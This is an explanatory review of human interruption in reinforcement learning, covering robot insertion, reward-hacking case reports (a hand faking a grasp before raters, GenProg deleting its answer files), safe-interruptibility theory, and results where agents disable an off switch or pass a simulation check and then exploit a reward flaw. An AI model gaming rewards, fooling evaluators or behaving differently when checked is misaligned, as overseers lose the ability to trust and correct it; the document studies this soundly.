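# Human interruption during reinforcement learning: what it prevents, what it suppresses and what it costs

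## What it means to interrupt an agent while it learns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulation or a workshop, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The designers choose what earns reward, and the agent learns how to earn it.

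*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides human involvement into four phases: developing the agent, training it, evaluating it and deploying it. Interruption belongs to the training phase. A person watches the agent practise and blocks an action, takes the controls, marks the behaviour as good or bad, or halts the run. This may prevent hours of useless trials and damage to a robot. But it requires someone to be present, and it may cut off a good method that the person mistook for an error.

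### A robot arm learning to insert a plug

Suppose a robot arm has to push an electric plug into a socket. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) found that an alignment error of one millimetre can make the insertion fail consistently. The arm must also press hard enough to overcome friction once the plug and socket touch.

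In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each attempt at the task, called an *episode*, starts with the gripper about 15 centimetres from its target. At every time step the agent receives the *state*, which consists of pictures from two wrist cameras, the gripper's position and speed, and the forces on it. The agent then picks an *action*, a small shift and turn of the gripper. The arm moves, and the cycle repeats with a new state until the plug is in or 300 steps have passed. A person marks the successes by hand, so the reward is 1 for a seated plug and 0 otherwise.

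The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule is nearly useless at first, and the agent improves it through *exploration*, or trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know. Exploration is slow when reward comes only at the end of a task. A robot arm moving at random, for example, almost never seats a plug, so it gets almost no reward to show which actions are better. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present a training system called HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. When they ran it on three manipulation tasks without human examples or corrections, the success rate was zero on all three.

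Designers can make the reward more informative. Schoettler and colleagues also tried a reward that rises as the gripper nears the socket. It subtracts points for vertical force until the plug is in, then adds points for pressing down. Each added term may help the agent learn, but it also creates another way for the reward to differ from what the designers wanted.

Many agents of this kind also learn a *value estimate*, a guess at the total reward still to come from a situation or an action. The network that makes the guess is the *critic*. Later rewards count for less: the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is a little below 1. In a common form of the method, the critic's guess for action a in state s moves towards

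r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value Q of the best action a′ in the state s′ that follows. Success thus spreads backwards from the last push to the approach that made it possible.

Discounting also favours finishing quickly. Liu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.97 and gave their agent one suboptimal demonstration of 99 steps. With that discount factor, a success after 99 steps is worth about 0.05 at the start, and a success after 54 steps about 0.2. The first version of the trained policy that succeeded in all 50 test episodes took 54 steps.

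### Degenerate and novel solutions

Unlike that shorter path, some surprises are unwelcome. A *degenerate solution* is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers on language models usually call it *reward hacking*, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, define as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward.

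Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The best-known case is probably the boat-race agent that circled for points and never finished the course. Newer reward methods can have the same problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with a learned model scoring camera images of each attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. The effect also appeared on a physical arm. The plug task could have a similar problem if the reward comes from a classifier that judges success from images. *End-to-End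 Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that a policy can reach states unlike those in the classifier's training data, which the classifier then wrongly labels as successes. For example, an arm might hold the plug so that it looks inserted from the wrist camera when it is not.

A *novel solution* does what the designers wanted in a way they did not foresee. *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026) reports one similar to the plug example. The robot had to seat steel reinforcing bars in the slots of a rack. In about a fifth of the insertions, the bar hit the rack first, and the policy backed it out and tried again until it went in, although the reward had no term for retries. In *SILO* (2026), a cable-laying robot tilted its gripper upwards, which nobody had specified. The tilt pressed the cable about 8 millimetres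 deeper than a comparison policy did, enough to seat it where the other policy failed.

Pulling a plug away from its socket looks like failure to someone watching for the first time, and so does pointing the gripper at the ceiling. The reinforcing-bar policy also had a bad habit that began the same way as its good one. After some collisions it kept turning the bar to work it into the slot, and the bar rolled in the grip until the robot could no longer recover it. An onlooker could not have known at the moment of collision which behaviour would follow. Experts also misjudge behaviour when it is new enough. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won after playing a move, now famous as Move 37, that made Go players suspect the operator of a mistake. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls their suspicion in Dharna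 and colleagues' collection.

Krakovna and colleagues place both sorts of solution on one spectrum and hold that there is no objective way to distinguish them. This seems too strong in the case of a plug, because one can test whether current flows. Schoettler and colleagues used a live connection as the reward in one of their experiments. But that test comes at the end of an episode, after the point when people are tempted to step in, and many tasks have no such test.

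### The ways a person can step in

An *intervention* is anything a person does during training that changes what the agent does or what reward it gets. An *interruption* is an intervention that stops or overrides the agent's own action. The *overseer* is whoever decides when to intervene, either a person or a program standing in for one. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places the overseer between the agent and the environment, able to alter the agent's actions and the states and rewards it receives. The effect on learning depends on whether an intervention changes the data (the states the agent visits and the actions carried out), the reward attached to those data, or both.

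| Form of intervention | In the plug task | Data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and replace | The overseer vetoes a push that would bend the pins and substitutes a lift | Change | Usually changes, through an added penalty |
| Takeover | The overseer steers the plug to the socket, then lets go | Change | Stays the same, unless the takeover itself carries a penalty |
| Penalty alone | The push goes ahead and the agent loses points | Stay the same at first | Changes |
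| Rating | The overseer scores attempts or picks the better of two | Stay the same at first | Changes |
| Stop and repair | The designers halt training and alter the reward or the set-up | Change if the set-up does | Changes if the designers rewrite it |

The words "at first" matter, since a changed reward leads to a changed policy, and a changed policy visits different states.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested blocking in video games. A person looked at each action the agent proposed. If the action would have been catastrophic, the person sent a safe one to the game instead and replaced the resulting reward with a penalty. Later a Blocker, a classifier trained to copy the person's decisions, replaced the person. This method requires an environment slow enough for a human to react in time. It also effectively changes how the environment responds to the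 agent's actions. For the plug agent, pushing down at a certain spot would make the arm go up. In the version that Abel and colleagues describe, the agent stays where it was and receives a large negative reward, with no sign that a person was responsible.

A penalty alone doesn't stop the agent from acting, so the agent has to make an error, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with this penalty-only setup to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the veto.

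In a *takeover*, the person steers for a while and then hands control back. HIL-SERL's operator does this with a 3D mouse, and the system stores the operator's actions alongside the agent's own. Liu and colleagues call for a takeover when the arm wavers around one position, moves steadily away from the socket because the value estimates are wrong, heads for an obstacle, or jams near the target. Some systems also use takeovers as a reward signal. *RLIF* (2023), which includes a peg-insertion task, gives a negative reward to the step just before the operator touches the mouse. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads a penalty over several preceding steps, with the most on the last, and applies it only to the first few takeovers in an episode so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for success.

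Rating an agent takes less skill than controlling it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a person watched two short clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. The training program inferred a reward from many such choices. *CueLearner* (2025) uses multiple-choice hints about how to improve an action. These hints carry more information than a score, and the trainer still does not have to work out the best action.

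The last form, stopping the run, changes the task for every later episode rather than correcting single actions. In the Lego case, the designers could add to the reward that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. If the agent has found a fault in the simulator or a gap in the set-up, rewriting the reward may not help, and the designers then have to fix the environment.

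### Whose behaviour the agent learns about

The effect of an interruption depends partly on which behaviour the value estimate describes. In *on-policy learning*, it describes the behaviour actually followed, including interruptions. If an operator rescues the plug every time it jams, an on-policy critic will learn that jamming ends well, which is true as long as the operator stays. *Off-policy learning* estimates the value of a different behaviour, such as the best one available, and can use records made by anyone, including an older version of the agent or a human operator. The formula given earlier is off-policy because it uses the value of the best next action, whichever action was actually taken. HIL-SERL relies on off-policy learning to learn from its operator's corrections. However, off-policy learning only partly protects value estimates from the effects of interruptions. Luo and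 colleagues warn HIL-SERL users against persistently giving long rescues that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates, particularly early in training. *ReF-HIL* (2026) likewise notes that when human recovery leads to success, it can raise the estimated value of the mistakes that came before it.

### Four questions for the evidence

Liu and colleagues found initial evidence on the plug task that intervention speeds learning. After 8 minutes of training, an agent with 20 demonstrations and no interventions failed all 50 tests. HIL-SERL, with a human operator correcting it, succeeded in all 50 after the same training time. So did Liu and colleagues' own system, which replaces the operator with automatic rules derived from one demonstration. This was an easy version of the task because the starting position never varied.

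A rising success rate cannot show whether intervention rules out degenerate solutions, because in the drawer experiment the specific failure became more common as the success rate rose. To find out, researchers have to count the bad behaviour and know how often it occurs when nobody intervenes.

Whether intervention suppresses novel solutions is harder to determine, because researchers can't observe a solution the agent never reached. Liu and colleagues switch off their guidance once the agent can manage alone, because the demonstration may not be optimal. When they left it on in a drawer-opening task, performance peaked at around 19,500 steps and then declined, which they attribute partly to the agent's reliance on outside corrections. This decline shows a loss of skill but does not prove that the agent missed a better method.

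The fourth question is how much human time all this takes. Minutes at the controls understate the total, since in most systems, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out, the operator must also monitor the robot and judge when to step in. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of human hours. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) did this with three types of plug and a robot that began at 10% success. After two hours of human work, the success rate was 20% when the researchers retrained the policy to imitate the corrections, and 53.3% when they used their own method.

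No one kind of evidence covers all four questions. Case reports show that an absurd solution can occur and how somebody noticed it, but not how often this happens. Theoretical work derives the effects of interruptions on learning from stated assumptions, which real agents may not meet. In games, researchers can easily repeat a run with and without an overseer, so they can measure speed and count the failures prevented, although they usually have to stipulate what counts as a disaster. Experiments with robots and simulated cars involve realistic controls and operators who get tired, but generally include fewer runs. Studies of overseers measure how accurately and promptly people step in. Detecting a lost solution requires training agents on the same task with and without human guidance, and a gap in performance points to the guidance only if little else differed. Observations from language-model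 training can establish where people still intervene in large commercial systems, but mostly lack a comparison run. Labour accounts give the hours and wages, which don't show whether the work did any good.

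## Case reports of absurd solutions and how people noticed them

An overseer can stop a degenerate solution only if it looks wrong early enough to act on. In some of the best-documented cases, anyone watching would have seen the fault within a minute. In others, nothing on the screen looked wrong, or the behaviour fooled the person judging it.

### Faults in plain view

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by two of its researchers, describes the boat-race agent. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the boat raced. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit, and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even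 though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

The researchers discovered this when they trained the agent, though the post doesn't specify how far into training. A spectator would have noticed the fire at once but might have blamed it on inexperience. The real fault becomes visible only over a longer stretch, when the boat returns to the same three targets. A good racer also steers towards targets, so an overseer who vetoed actions one at a time would have found little to veto. Someone rating whole attempts could have spotted the problem more easily. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling, which is plausible, but the post reports no run that tested it. Spotting the problem quickly wasn't urgent, since a boat circling in a game wastes only computer time.

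*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program Murphy wrote to play old Nintendo games, including Tetris. The paper appeared at a joke conference, but the software is real. The program uses a short recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tend to rise. It then tries many sequences of button presses in an emulator, a software copy of the console, and keeps those that raise the values most. It trains no policy, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent. In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as soon as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

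Here the fault was a single button press, and a spectator had plenty of time to notice it because the screen stayed frozen. But vetoing the press would have gained very little, because the game would have ended a moment later and the program would have been just as bad at stacking.

A general ban on pausing would also have prevented useful pauses. In another game, Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, when its character was in trouble. During the pause it kept generating possible continuations until it chanced on a good one. It then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy considered banning the pause button but was reluctant to do it.

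Many of the other well-known cases come from digital evolution, in which a program copies and varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best. The scoring rule, or *fitness function*, serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. An overseer here would discard a candidate rather than block an action. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers in the field.

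In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each body settle before the measurement began.

Peter Krcah later wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into motionless towers. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times better than before. When Krcah watched one, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot swung up into the air.

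Anyone watching a single trial could have spotted either fault in seconds. Krcah's second attempt also shows the limits of stopping a run to rewrite the reward, because the fix removed one exploit but allowed another.

### Faults behind good scores

Krcah had a suspiciously large number to investigate, but often the numbers improve as they would in normal training. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Jakob Foerster recalls training teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, and the researchers believed that training was on course. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. Outside it, the game's built-in program took over and fought the battle competently. The researchers fixed this by changing how the simulator handled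 the boundary.

An automatic check can miss a fault that a person would see at a glance. In a case from October 2026, Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid in several skills, including lifting a leg. The training program raised the target height each time the robot's average error, taken over ten joints and the whole motion, fell below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). The robot kept both feet on the floor. Its hip missed the target by 59 degrees, but the average error was only about 4 degrees, so the robot passed every check and the program raised the target seven times.

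The arithmetic explains why. If one joint in ten misses by an angle e for about 30% of the motion, it adds

0.3 × e ÷ 10 = 0.03e

to the average, so a 59-degree miss adds less than 2 degrees. With that threshold, the check could not have rejected any error that the hip was physically able to make.

In another stage of the same project, Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist. The waist then stayed jammed at its 45-degree limit on every step. This faulty policy still earned a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7), and the robot fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%).

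Bora ran 2,048 copies of the robot at once for about 13,500 rounds, or roughly 3,700 hours of simulated practice, which is more than anyone could have watched. But the twisted waist was present on every step, so a few seconds of video from any one copy would have shown it.

However, noticing the fault would not have been enough to teach the robot to lift its leg. The motion it was meant to copy was impossible because it put the centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. An overseer who penalised the robot for keeping both feet down would therefore have been pushing it to fall. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a real lift. The remedy was to correct the motion by leaning the supporting leg.

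Two of the anecdotes in Lehman and colleagues' collection involve faults that a person watching would probably not have caught in time. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the plane and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. Feldt knew the problem well enough to expect it to be hard, so the quick success made him suspicious, and he traced it to a fault in the simulator. The software was applying so much force that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator recorded as no stress.

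The other anecdote concerns GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. In one experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare against and gave every candidate a perfect score. Blocking should work best against a single harmful action like this, but the deletion happened too fast for a person to block. The researchers discovered it later, when they inspected high-scoring programs that plainly didn't work. Making the files read-only would have been a better safeguard than having a person watch.

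### When the behaviour fools the overseer

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The reward came from people's choices between pairs of clips, the form of rating described earlier. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. In the earlier cases, a person who looked in the right place saw the fault. This case is more troubling because people were looking, and their approval trained the agent.

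Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the method behind the experiment. A network predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and R is the sum of those predictions over the clip. The method assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If R₁ is one point higher than R₂, for example, the person should choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's choices, and the agent then learns to maximise the predicted reward. So if raters prefer clips in which the hand covers the object, the agent is rewarded for covering the object. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that 10% of answers are random. That helps with random slips, but a rater with a misleading camera angle makes the same mistake every time.

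OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Watching more from the same angle or slowing the simulation would not have helped. The post doesn't say who first noticed the trick or when. *When your AIs deceive you* draws the general lesson that training on human feedback can reward bad behaviour whenever it looks better to the evaluator than it is.

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same research, argues more confidently that a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues have some evidence for this from the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The problem arose after the feedback had stopped, and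 bad judgement was not to blame, because a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. The two cases are compatible, because continued oversight catches faults that appear late, provided the overseer can see them.

Automatic overseers have the same weakness. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to prevent any mutation that made small self-copying programs copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs. After Ofria varied the inputs, the programs that spread were ones that used their speed-up only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. Ofria finally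 solved the problem by tracking copying rates continuously along each line of descent, with no separate test.

### Good solutions that look like accidents

Researchers welcomed some of the surprises in this literature. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg, so they first used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits. The search grouped gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest one it found in each group. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait that did this. When they played the video, they saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

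An overseer would very probably have stopped this on sight, because a walking robot on its back looks as if it has fallen. Many simulated walking tasks automate this judgement by ending the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The rule saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because the thrashing after a fall would otherwise count against the good steps before it.

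Dharna and colleagues report that Sumeet Batra's team, while searching for varied gaits, dropped the rule that cut off an episode when a simulated humanoid fell. The agent then fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, torso and hands raised, its feet hardly touching the ground. The cut-off, a form of interruption, had prevented it from learning this gait. That is a loss if the goal is to catalogue gaits, but not if the humanoid needs to carry boxes.

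Other finds had clearer practical value. In an experiment with a robot arm, researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them. An operator who saw a physical arm swing its closed gripper into an object would have good reason to stop it.

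Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. A well-known textbook design does this with gentle steering corrections, but many of their robots spun their way to the light instead. The spinning robots got stuck in corners less often and coped better with differences between individual machines, even though spinning looks wasteful. They also worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design could not correct itself quickly enough. An overseer who took over and steered straight for the light would have been teaching the less robust method.

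A change that makes a solution worse can lead to a better one later. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved programs to check whether two numbers were equal, the most complex task in their system. In several of the successful populations, the line of descent included mutations that made the programs worse, two of which cut fitness by half. Those mutations set up later ones that completed the task. Discarding every program that got worse would have ended these lines, although others might have completed the task in a different way.

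Experts can also be right to reject a surprising solution that works. Dharna and colleagues recount how DeepMind trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, at the Swiss Plasma Center. The agent astonished the physicists by holding the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. The team took those coils away from the agent and had to retrain it, but it still controlled the plasma. Someone watching only the plasma would have approved of the first solution. The physicists rejected it because they knew something about the machine that nobody had written into the reward.

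### What the collections leave out

These reports don't show how common such solutions are. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26. Neither collection counts the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often surprises occur, and they note that papers usually report only the final, successful experiment. The collections also leave out faults that nobody noticed, so people may be worse at noticing faults than these reports suggest.

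Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether a spectator would have caught the circling boat. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome, and anyone who asks about the boat already knows that it circles. A spectator in 2016 would have seen a boat on fire and driving badly, and might reasonably have let it train for another hour to see if it improved.

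The cases also don't show how often interruption would have helped. The false grasp comes closest, because OpenAI changed what the raters could see and reports that this addressed the problem. But the post gives no figures for how often the hand missed the object before or after the change.

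## Theory: how interruptions change what an agent learns

Case reports rarely show how an interruption changed an agent's later behaviour, but theorists can work this out from the agent's learning rule. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside for a box therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

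Here the interruptions bias the robot against the more important job, even though the designers chose the reward correctly. In the previous section's cases, the reward was usually wrong and the overseer might have corrected the problem.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, rather than as something the world does to the agent. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

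θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s).

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, which might make a robot stop moving or step back from a cliff. I(s), a number from 0 to 1, sets how likely an interruption is in state s, and θ caps that likelihood. If I(s) is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and its own policy the rest of the time. These probabilities apply after someone has pressed the red button, so when θ is below 1, the button is designed to fail some of the time.

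An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. The formal definition compares two values at each situation the interrupted agent reaches: the value of switching to the best uninterrupted policy, and the value of letting the agent's own policy run on uninterrupted. For any rule for interrupting and any interruption policy, there must be a schedule on which θ rises to 1 while the gap between these values shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

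### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, a again earns 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the overseer interrupts at least half the time, the second reward averages at most 0.5, and the total is at most

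1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75.

The last term generously assumes no further interruptions. Staying in the first state and always taking b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will therefore take b forever. Since it never enters the second state, nobody interrupts it again.

While the overseer is present, this agent is right, because 1.8 is more than 1.75. It loses reward once the interruptions end, because it still takes 1.8 when it could get 2. A safely interruptible agent gives up some reward under supervision to learn a policy suited to a world without it, which is worthwhile only if the supervision will end.

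Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, makes this trade-off without modification. It keeps a table with one value for each action in each state, and after every step it moves the entry for the action just taken towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the formula given earlier. Suppose the agent takes a in the first state, receives 1 and arrives in the second state, where the overseer forces b. The first update uses the best entry in the second state, which is the one for a, even though the agent is about to do b. The forced step changes only the entry for b in the second state, and correctly marks b as a poor action there. When no interruption comes, the agent takes a and learns that it earns a reward of 1. In the first state, the entries settle at 2 for a and 1.9 for b (0.9 now, plus half of 2 later).

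Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, moves the entry towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If the overseer forces b, the low value of b lowers the entry for the previous step. After enough interruptions, a looks worse than b in the first state, and the agent stays there.

Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" fixes Sarsa by changing one term in its update. It draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy, even when the overseer has just made the agent take a different action. The Q-table then converges to the same values as in Q-learning.

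### Why the interruptions must sometimes fail

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An overseer who always interrupts at the same point prevents this. If the agent never gets to take action a in the second state, the table entry for that action keeps its initial value. This is the formal version of the worry that interruptions stop agents from finding novel solutions. For example, the simulated humanoid in the previous section could not learn to push itself along on its hips while a rule ended every episode in which it fell.

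Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ approach 1 slowly. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, θ is 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, and the agent's own policy picks a random action with probability 1/√n. The chance that the interruption fails and the agent also explores is then 1/n. The sum of these chances over all visits, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely many times.

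The agent rarely tries actions that neither it nor the overseer favours, though. Suppose a state has four actions and the overseer wants to interrupt on every visit. Each such action gets about 2.4 tries on average in the first 10,000 visits, and about 3.6 in the first million. So the theorem rules out losing a good solution forever, but the agent may still not find it within any training run that someone would pay for.

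The schedule also makes the agent less safe. The button fails one time in ten on the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred on the ten-thousandth, which is alarming if the overseer is trying to prevent an irreversible accident, such as a fall from a cliff. The proof excludes such accidents by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without breaking the guarantee.

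They also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They offer this result as a counterexample to the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. In that proof θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps.

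### When the overseer checks the whole policy

An overseer may also want to know what the agent would do in other states, and could find out by, for instance, running its policy in a simulator before letting it act. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the model to cover this. It adds to the usual description of an environment a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent ends up carrying out action a in state s when its policy is π. With no overseer, this is π(a | s). Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can represent an overseer who simulates the agent or inspects its network. It can also represent accidents, such as a damaged motor.

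Langlois and Everitt show that how an algorithm responds to overrides depends on the quantity its updates aim at. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had instead attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to one being off-policy and the other on-policy. But Sarsa with the repair described above, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and ignores overrides. Ordinary Sarsa takes account of overrides at future steps but not at the current one. An evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, adapts to any override that affects the total.

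Langlois and Everitt's simulation-oversight test illustrates the consequences. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it gets the other. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the overseer runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, for ten million steps per run. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy.

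| Algorithm | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

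The averages follow from the rules of the test, including the one-in-ten switch. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa started with the intended behaviour because of how they broke ties between equal values, and lost it as they learned. As a result, Q-learning's score fell from nearly 2 per episode to nearly −3 and stayed there. The evolution strategy needed far more data than the others and learned a policy that behaves well during the check, then exploits the flaw once the overseer lets it through.

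Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they earn the least. An overseer who has to stop an agent repeatedly can see that something is wrong with the reward, whereas the evolution strategy's policy gives no such sign. This is a good argument if someone investigates the stoppages and repairs the reward. Otherwise the agent will exploit the flaw as soon as the overseer leaves, since the interruptions never lowered its estimate of the value of doing so. A three-state test also cannot show how readily a large network would learn to pass the check.

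Ignoring overrides can itself be a fault. Langlois and Everitt ran the same four algorithms on adapted versions of two grid worlds from Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent must pass through a corridor where an interruption stops it half the time, unless it first detours to a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a flask of whisky gives a small bonus but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so it struggles to reach the gold. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

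Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the training program records. If it records the action the agent carried out, Q-learning ignores the override. If it records the action the agent chose, the override becomes part of how the world responds, and the agent learns to plan around it. This works only when the override depends on the agent's choice in the current state, and not on what it would do in other states.

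### Blocking with a penalty

The blocking scheme that Abel and colleagues describe penalizes the agent for the action it proposed, and the agent retains what it learned after the overseer has gone. Blocking with a penalty can therefore correct a flawed reward, which a silent interruption cannot. But if the overseer blocks a good action by mistake, the agent learns to avoid that action too.

Abel and colleagues work out how much an overseer has to know to avoid this. Suppose the overseer has a rough estimate of the value of every action in every state, and no estimate is off by more than β. The overseer blocks an action only if its estimated value is more than 2β below that of the best-looking action in the same state. The truly best action always survives, because at worst its own estimate is β too low and a rival's is β too high, a difference of 2β. A bad action can survive if its estimate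 is β too high while the best action's is β too low. Adding the 2β margin gives

true value of any permitted action ≥ best value − 4β.

If values run from 0 to 1, as they do for the robot with the plug, an overseer who is never off by more than β = 0.05 would block no good actions and would allow only actions valued within 0.2 of the best. At β = 0.25 the guarantee rules nothing out, because 4β equals the whole range.

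Abel and colleagues state the bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action followed by optimal play. An agent that makes the worst permitted choice at every step could lose as much as 4β/(1 − γ), or about 133β at the plug experiment's discount factor of 0.97.

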